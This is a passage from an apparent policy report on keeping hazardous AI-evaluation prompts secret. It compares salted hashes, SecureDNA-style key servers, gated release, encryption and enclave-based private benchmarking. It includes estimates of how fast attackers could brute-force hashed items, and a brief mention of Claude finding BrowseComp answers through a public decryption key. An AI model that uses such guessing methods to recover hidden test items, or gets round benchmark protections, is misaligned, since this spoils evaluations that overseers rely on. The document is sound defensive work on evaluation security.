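Concealing information can draw attention to it. Bostrom writes that "secrets have a special allure" and notes that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Bricman worries that hashed answers could have the same effect. He also cites a report that Al-Qaeda took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said how easy they were to make.

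Neither example is much like a list of hashes. The British government was trying to suppress a book that people could buy elsewhere, and Al-Qaeda's enemies were not hiding anything. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an AI model's refusal may prompt determined users to look elsewhere because they recognize it as a safety measure. The study did not test whether hashed prompts have this effect. Readers of a paper on dangerous capabilities also know that it is withholding something before they reach the hashes, and random identifiers would make that just as obvious.

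Unlike a random identifier, a hash gives attackers a puzzle with a clear solution. Bricman expects some attackers to want to show off their skill in security or in the dangerous subject. If the salt is public, they could post a recovered text and anyone could confirm that it was genuine. The same check would work on a leaked prompt, which readers might otherwise dismiss as a fake.

Bricman proposes adding many less sensitive items, including some deliberate false leads. He compares this to leaks of millions of hashed passwords, where attackers have too many accounts to study each one and few are important. The extra items would add little protection with a fast hash. Testing ten million guesses against 5,000 separately salted items instead of 500 would take a graphics card 2.5 seconds instead of 0.25. With the slow hash on 10,000 processor cores, the same change would lengthen the search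 from almost a year to more than nine years.

Dilution also makes scores harder to interpret. If 10% of the items are sensitive, Bricman notes, a model could score 90% while missing all of them, or 10% by getting only those right. He considers both cases very unlikely, but less extreme ones can also mislead:

| Model | Ordinary items right (90% of the test) | Sensitive items right (10% of the test) | Total score |
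|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 83% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Model A has the higher score, but model B correctly answers four times as many of the items that worry the evaluator. An evaluator who runs the test privately can report separate scores for the two groups of items without revealing which items are in each. In a public hashmark, a developer would need labels to calculate those scores, and attackers could use the labels to skip the false leads.

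### What secrecy costs

An evaluator could avoid these dangers by publishing almost nothing, but outsiders would have to take the results on trust. McCaslin and colleagues argue that science advances only if others can scrutinise, replicate and build on findings, and that reports on AI models often leave out basic details of their tests. They cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning about companies that supply the evidence for their own safety claims.

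Hashes solve only a small part of this problem. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Hashes could have shown that the new questions differed from the originals, but someone would still have to read the questions to judge whether they were clear, correctly marked or relevant to a real threat.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that the field would benefit from sharing more detail with a wider group of reviewers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, recommends giving enough information for people to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. Zhang and colleagues found that biology novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They call this finding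 an attention hazard, but they applied this reasoning and published the aggregate results without operational details, arguing that concealing the results would have made it harder to develop safeguards.

Insiders can also have their own reasons to oppose publication. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets brings status and power. To guard against this, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. SecureBio says in its reports whether redactions affect the conclusions, and does not let developers remove unfavourable results.

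### How sensitivity and ease of guessing combine

The added risk from publishing a hash is roughly

*g* × *d*,

where *g* is the chance that an attacker's list contains the hidden text, and *d* is the harm that a match would add to what the attacker could already do. With a public salt, some invented values might look like this:

| Hidden text | Chance of a match (*g*) | Added harm (*d*) | Risk (*g* × *d*) |
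|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request copied from a public collection | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| An original request without technical detail | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| A long original prompt with technical detail | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| The same long prompt, published with one word blacked out | 0.9 | 300 | 270 |
| A short reference answer on a hazardous subject | 0.8 | 500 | 400 |

The long prompt contains the most dangerous text but has the lowest risk, because hardly anyone could guess it. Publishing all but one word of it causes much of the harm immediately, so a match would then add only 300 instead of 1,000. But it also makes the last word easy to find, so the hash becomes far riskier. The short answer has the highest risk because it is both useful and easy to guess.

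Nobody can measure *d* precisely, so evaluators can use the formula only to rank their items. A long private salt lowers the risk for every item. If the salt has a 1% chance of leaking, the risk for the short answer falls from 400 to 4, which is still higher than the risk for the copied request with a public salt. The ranking can change after publication, because better language models will make many texts easier to guess and a match will add less danger if the information becomes widely known.

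## What other methods protect hidden items, and what do they cost?

A long private salt prevents outsiders from guessing a hidden item, but also from checking one. Other methods let more people check or use the items, but require the owner to run servers, vet applicants or trust special hardware.

### Why SecureDNA could not use ordinary hashes

Companies that make DNA to order compare orders with lists of hazardous sequences to avoid producing the genes of dangerous viruses and toxins. A complete public list would show everyone which sequences worry experts. But if the list were secret and companies sent their orders to its keeper for checking, they could reveal customers' trade secrets. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free screening service intended to keep both the list and the orders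 private.

SecureDNA divides each order into overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long, and checks them for exact matches against its list. DNA has four letters, so there are 4³⁰ (about 1.2 × 10¹⁸) possible pieces of that length. If SecureDNA published SHA-256 hashes of the listed pieces, a thousand graphics cards could try every possibility in 16 hours. Looking for known viruses would be much faster because researchers have already published their sequences. A virus with 30,000 letters has about 30,000 such pieces, which one card could hash in under two microseconds.

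A public salt would not stop outsiders from testing guesses against the list. A secret key would, but the DNA companies and the list's operator would both need it. Any company could then test guesses, and the operator could work out what customers had ordered.

### How to hash a sequence without showing it to the server

Baum and colleagues use an oblivious pseudorandom function, a keyed hash that two parties compute together. The DNA company supplies the sequence and a server supplies the key, and neither learns what the other supplied. SecureDNA also splits the key among several servers, so that no single server has all of it. Each check has five steps:

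1. The company uses a public hash function to turn a piece of DNA, *x*, into a member *M*(*x*) of a mathematical group, a set in which multiplying two members always gives another member.
2. It blinds this value by choosing a random number *β* and computing *X* = *M*(*x*)^*β*, then sends *X* to the key servers.
3. Each server has a share of the key, *kᵢ*. It raises *X* to the power *λᵢkᵢ* and returns the answer. The multiplier *λᵢ* is public and depends on which servers take part.
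4. The company multiplies the answers together, which gives *M*(*x*)^(*βk*), where *k* is the full key. Raising this to the power 1/*β* removes the blinding and leaves the hash, *M*(*x*)^*k*.
5. The company sends the hash to a separate database server, which looks for it in a table of hazardous pieces hashed with the same key.

In a small example, servers 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 6, 7 and 8, and any two of them can do the calculation. The shares lie on the line *y* = *x* + 5, and the key is the line's height at zero, which is 5. Two shares determine the line, but one reveals nothing about the key. For servers 1 and 2, the key equals 2 × 6 − 7, so server 1 uses the power 12 and server 2 uses the power −7. To keep the numbers small, every result below is the remainder after division by 23. Powers then repeat every 11 steps, so the power 12 is equivalent to 1, and −7 to 4.

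| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the piece of DNA | *M*(*x*) | 3 |
| Blind it with *β* = 4 | 3⁴ | 12 |
| Server 1 applies its share | 12¹ | 12 |
| Server 2 applies its share | 12⁴ | 13 |
| Multiply the two answers | 12 × 13 | 18 |
| Remove the blinding | 18³ | 13 |

(The third power undoes the fourth because 4 × 3 = 12, which is equivalent to 1.) The result, 13, is also the remainder for 3⁵, although neither server had the key, 5.

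The key servers receive only the blinded value, 12. Any piece of DNA could have produced 12 with some choice of *β*, so the servers can't work out the piece, however much computing power they have. The database server receives only the final hashes, but these still reveal the length of the order, which hazards it matches, and possibly whether different customers ordered the same piece.

### Counting the guesses

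An attacker can test guesses against an ordinary hash on their own computer without anyone noticing. Under SecureDNA, even someone who stole the table of hashes would have to query the key servers for every guess, and the servers can limit how many queries they answer. If an evaluator used this method and allowed each checker 100 guesses a day, one checker would need 274 years to try ten million candidate prompts, compared with half a millisecond for an ordinary hash.

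SecureDNA has to allow more queries, because an order of only 1,000 letters contains 971 overlapping pieces of 30 letters. Its prototype could screen ten billion letters a year, and a graphics card can compute that many plain hashes in half a second. The prototype's servers cost about $8,000 a year.

A limit on guesses works only if the servers can identify who is sending them. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) presented *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They found a weakness in authentication, the step in which two computers establish each other's identity, but did not break the cryptography. A DNA company's computer could verify that it had reached a genuine server, but the server could not reliably verify which company was connecting. This weakened the limits, because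 the servers count requests separately for each client.

The researchers judged the risk low, partly because SecureDNA also monitors its servers for unusual activity. But Sherman and colleagues advise against using monitoring as the first line of defence, because it is expensive and hard to keep up for years. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixes the weakness with a change of about five lines.

They also disagreed with SecureDNA's team about how much the list's secrecy matters. The team considered it less important than the privacy of orders because public documents already describe most known hazards. Evaluators can make the same argument about prompts copied from public benchmarks, but in both cases it fails for new hazards that few people know about.

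### What an evaluator would gain from key servers

Two laboratories could use key servers to find prompts they have in common without showing each other the rest. With slow hashes that each have their own salt, comparing 1,000 prompts with a list of 500 takes almost a year on one processor core. With one shared key, the comparison takes only 1,000 requests, and the servers can refuse any more. An attacker with ten million candidates would need ten million requests. But the requests don't reveal the prompts to the servers, so the servers can't distinguish an honest comparison from a small, well-chosen attack.

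The evaluator could also list several wordings of each prompt. SecureDNA similarly lists predicted variants of hazardous sequences, which partly makes up for the limits of exact matching.

To steal the key, an attacker has to break into enough servers at about the same time, which means three of five in the design that Baum and colleagues illustrate. The servers regularly replace their shares of the key with new ones, and old shares don't work with new ones. The key itself stays the same, so an evaluator could refresh the shares without changing any published hashes. But if the key did leak, anyone who had saved the hashes could use it to test guesses offline, just as with a leaked salt.

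Unlike SHA-256, this method also depends on the key *k* being hard to work out from *M*(*x*) and *M*(*x*)^*k*. Baum and colleagues suggest using an elliptic curve such as Curve25519. Anyone who could do the calculation could get the key from one ordinary request. If the undisclosed discoveries that US agencies warned about in December 2026 make that calculation possible, the owner would have to switch to another method, and hashes already published would lose their protection.

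### Releasing the text to approved people

An owner can also leave the items as ordinary text and control who receives them. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request BioTIER's 542 expert-written prompts, while the public can see a tracker of models' scores. Repeated testing showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on prompts it should refuse rose by almost 30% over three months, after Google added refusals to its programming interface, while its answers to benign prompts were unaffected.

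Outsiders have to take such findings on trust. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model scored 64.6% on the 398 prompts that models should refuse, the second highest score of 13 models. Readers without access can't see which prompts Beam answered or check that all 13 models received the same version of the set. SecureBio could make it easier to check the version by publishing one hash of the whole file, which developers could print with their scores. This hash would help attackers little, because they would have to get every prompt right at once to match it.

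Approved users can leak items by accident or train models on them. SecureBio keeps a hold-out set of tasks for its private tests that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the hold-out set, its developer may have trained it on the shared tasks. SecureBio also adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find. These measures help detect a leak but can't reverse it.

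The release plan for *BioDisclose* has two levels. The public will get descriptions of the 24 scenarios with sensitive details removed, redacted prompt templates, scoring rules, code and overall results. Researchers who want the unredacted high-risk prompts or the most detailed responses will have to state their purpose, intended use, affiliation and plans for handling the data. They must agree not to redistribute the material or use it to enhance capabilities, and may receive only the part they need.

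The plan also allows releasing labels without the responses they describe. A reader could then confirm the reported rate at which GPT-5.6-Sol gave detailed or more dangerous answers (103 of 480 prompts, or 21.5%), but could not judge whether the labels were right.

DeLeeuw protects BioRefusalAudit's restricted prompts with a lighter gate, a signed attestation. The project's Hippocratic License also forbids uses that violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. DeLeeuw chose this licence because a violation can lead to a civil claim, whereas common open-source licences don't restrict harmful use in this way. But the owner has to discover the violation and find the person responsible, and the threat of a civil claim is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime. A light gate is easier to justify for BioRefusalAudit than for BioTIER because DeLeeuw wrote prompts that a lecturer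 could say aloud in a university biology class.

Stricter gates also exclude some honest users. DeLeeuw, the independent researcher who built BioRefusalAudit, might struggle with a form that asks for an institutional affiliation. And someone has to spend time reviewing applications for as long as researchers want to repeat the evaluation.

### Encrypting the items and controlling the keys

Encryption lets an owner store or send the items without relying on the security of every computer that handles them. It failed to hide the BrowseComp answers from Claude because, as The Decoder reports, the key was in public code. An evaluator with hazardous items would instead generate a random key and give it only to vetted researchers.

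The owner can encrypt the items once, then encrypt the items' key separately for each researcher, using that researcher's public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with a researcher's public key, but only that researcher can decrypt it. If the mild and hazardous items have different keys, the owner can give a researcher access to one group without the other.

Standard encryption also prevents outsiders from testing guesses, even if an item is only one word long. It uses a secret key and a fresh value for each message, so encrypting a guess does not reproduce the owner's file. The file's size can still reveal the length of a short item. Encrypting the whole set as one file, or adding padding, hides each item's length.

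Outsiders can use a hash of the encrypted file to check that the file has not changed, but they can't judge the quality of the items inside. A researcher with the key can read everything and run an ordinary test, including one in which a language model compares free-form answers.

The owner can't take a key back after sharing it. A researcher may have saved the decrypted text, and anyone with a copy of the encrypted file can read it if the key leaks years later. Someone could also save the file now and wait for a weakness to be found in the public-key method that protects the key. Putting the encrypted file behind a login reduces the number of saved copies. The owner can also put a different canary string in each researcher's file to trace a leaked copy to its source. The strings should be outside the text covered by any commitment, or the researchers' copies would not match the published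 value.

### Bringing the model to the items

Even careful, approved researchers usually have to send the items to the company that runs a commercial model in order to test it. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 42% of the papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 this way. The survey estimated that researchers had exposed 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks.

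Private benchmarking lets an evaluator test a model without showing its developer the items. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can download them and run the test in private. For a closed model, both sides can send their material to a third party they trust. They can also use an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's operator can't read it. With secure multi-party computation, the two sides calculate the result by exchanging encrypted messages, and neither has to give its secrets to anyone else.

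TRUCE supports all of these arrangements as well as ordinary testing through a developer's interface. Rajore and colleagues measured the costs of three of them, using Llama 2 7B and a set of 5,153 items. The total times below follow from their figures for one item:

| Arrangement | Time per item | Time for the whole set | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.0530 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 25.5 GB |
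| Enclave | 0.0535 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 25.5 GB |
| Secure multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

The enclave took only about 1% longer than the third party's ordinary computer. Secure multi-party computation took over 200 times as long and exchanged nearly 39 GB of data per item, mostly because the two sides must communicate throughout the calculation. It also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, and the efficient version used in this test relies on both sides following the instructions honestly.

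An enclave uses a hash to show what software it is running. The chip hashes the software as it starts and signs the result with a secret key that its manufacturer can vouch for. The evaluator and the model's developer compare this hash with the hash of the software they agreed on. If the hashes match, the evaluator sends the enclave its encrypted items and the developer sends its encrypted model. The enclave then runs the test and releases the score. Hashing suits this job well because the software can be public and the parties only need to recognise it.

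*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the public. Its enclave signs and publishes a record that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset. Customers can later check that they are using the model that achieved the score.

Their prototype was slow and expensive because it used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics card. The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the similar processor and 48 times as much as the graphics card. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 for the second comparison, but that is the ratio between the two machines without enclaves. Newer graphics cards have their own enclaves, which is why Rajore and colleagues found such a small difference.

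### The first test of a closed frontier model

In November 2026, *Double Blind Evals* reported a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100 graphics card. A 2024 trial had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data. The new test used private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a non-profit AI evaluation institute, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and assessed them.

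According to the paper, this method adds less than 5% computing overhead. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort. Each side has to check that the other's code will not send its secrets out of the enclave, even though that code may itself be secret. The proposed solution lets each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts use only approved operations that cannot communicate outside the enclave.

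The pilot did not fully achieve this. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI accepted an arrangement in which it could not inspect or restrict all of it. Google owned both the model and the cloud service that ran the enclave, and its services verified the enclave's signed hash. An enclave protects the items only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not work together against the evaluator, and here the cloud provider was the company the evaluator wanted to hide the prompts from. A cloud service independent of Google would have provided stronger evidence that the method works between parties who distrust each other.

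Hardware flaws are another risk. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test in enclaves from different manufacturers, so readers can choose which result to trust. But each added enclave receives the items, and a flaw in any one can leak them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems ready for everyday use. Different kinds of enclave still lack a common standard for proving that they are secure.

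### Matching the method to the purpose

The methods differ in what an outsider can check and how much damage a leak causes:

| Method | What it hides | What outsiders can check | Whom the owner must trust | What happens after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash with a long private salt | The text, from anyone without the salt | Nothing until the owner reveals the text and salt | Anyone who holds the salt | A leaked salt allows unlimited guessing |
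| Key servers | The listed text, and each checker's guesses | Whether their own text is on the list | Enough of the servers' operators | A stolen key allows unlimited guessing |
| Gated text | The text, from people without approval | Published scores and labels | Every approved reader | The text is out, with no guessing needed |
| Encrypted file | The text, from anyone without the key | Whether the file has changed | Everyone who holds the key | A leaked key opens every saved copy |
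| Enclave | The items and the model, from each other's owners | Which software, model and items produced a score | The cloud provider and chip manufacturer | A flaw can expose both the items and the model |
| Secure multi-party computation | The items and the model, from each other's owners | Usually only the score | The other side, to follow the instructions | Each side's own copy can still leak |

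For most evaluations with hazardous items, it is sensible to give each item a random public identifier and a commitment with its own secret salt, and to let only approved reviewers read the text. Readers can then use the identifiers to follow items through the results, and reviewers can check the texts they receive against the commitments. This requires no special hardware, so the main work is deciding whom to approve and storing the text and salts safely.

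Key servers are worth adding if several laboratories regularly need to compare their prompts. For a single comparison, it would be easier for the two sides to let someone they both trust read the two lists.

An evaluator who tests closed models can add an enclave and publish a hash of the complete set of items before the first run. Later records with the same hash would show that successive models were given the same test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* suggests using a hash similarly to show a developer's progress on a private benchmark, with a mathematical proof in place of the enclave. If neither the enclave nor the proof is practical, the evaluator can send some items through the company's ordinary interface, treat them as exposed, and save the rest for later tests.

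A few reference answers may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements. The owner can keep them on a computer without a network connection, publish only random identifiers for them, and invite reviewers to read them in person. Other researchers would also have to visit to repeat that part of the evaluation.
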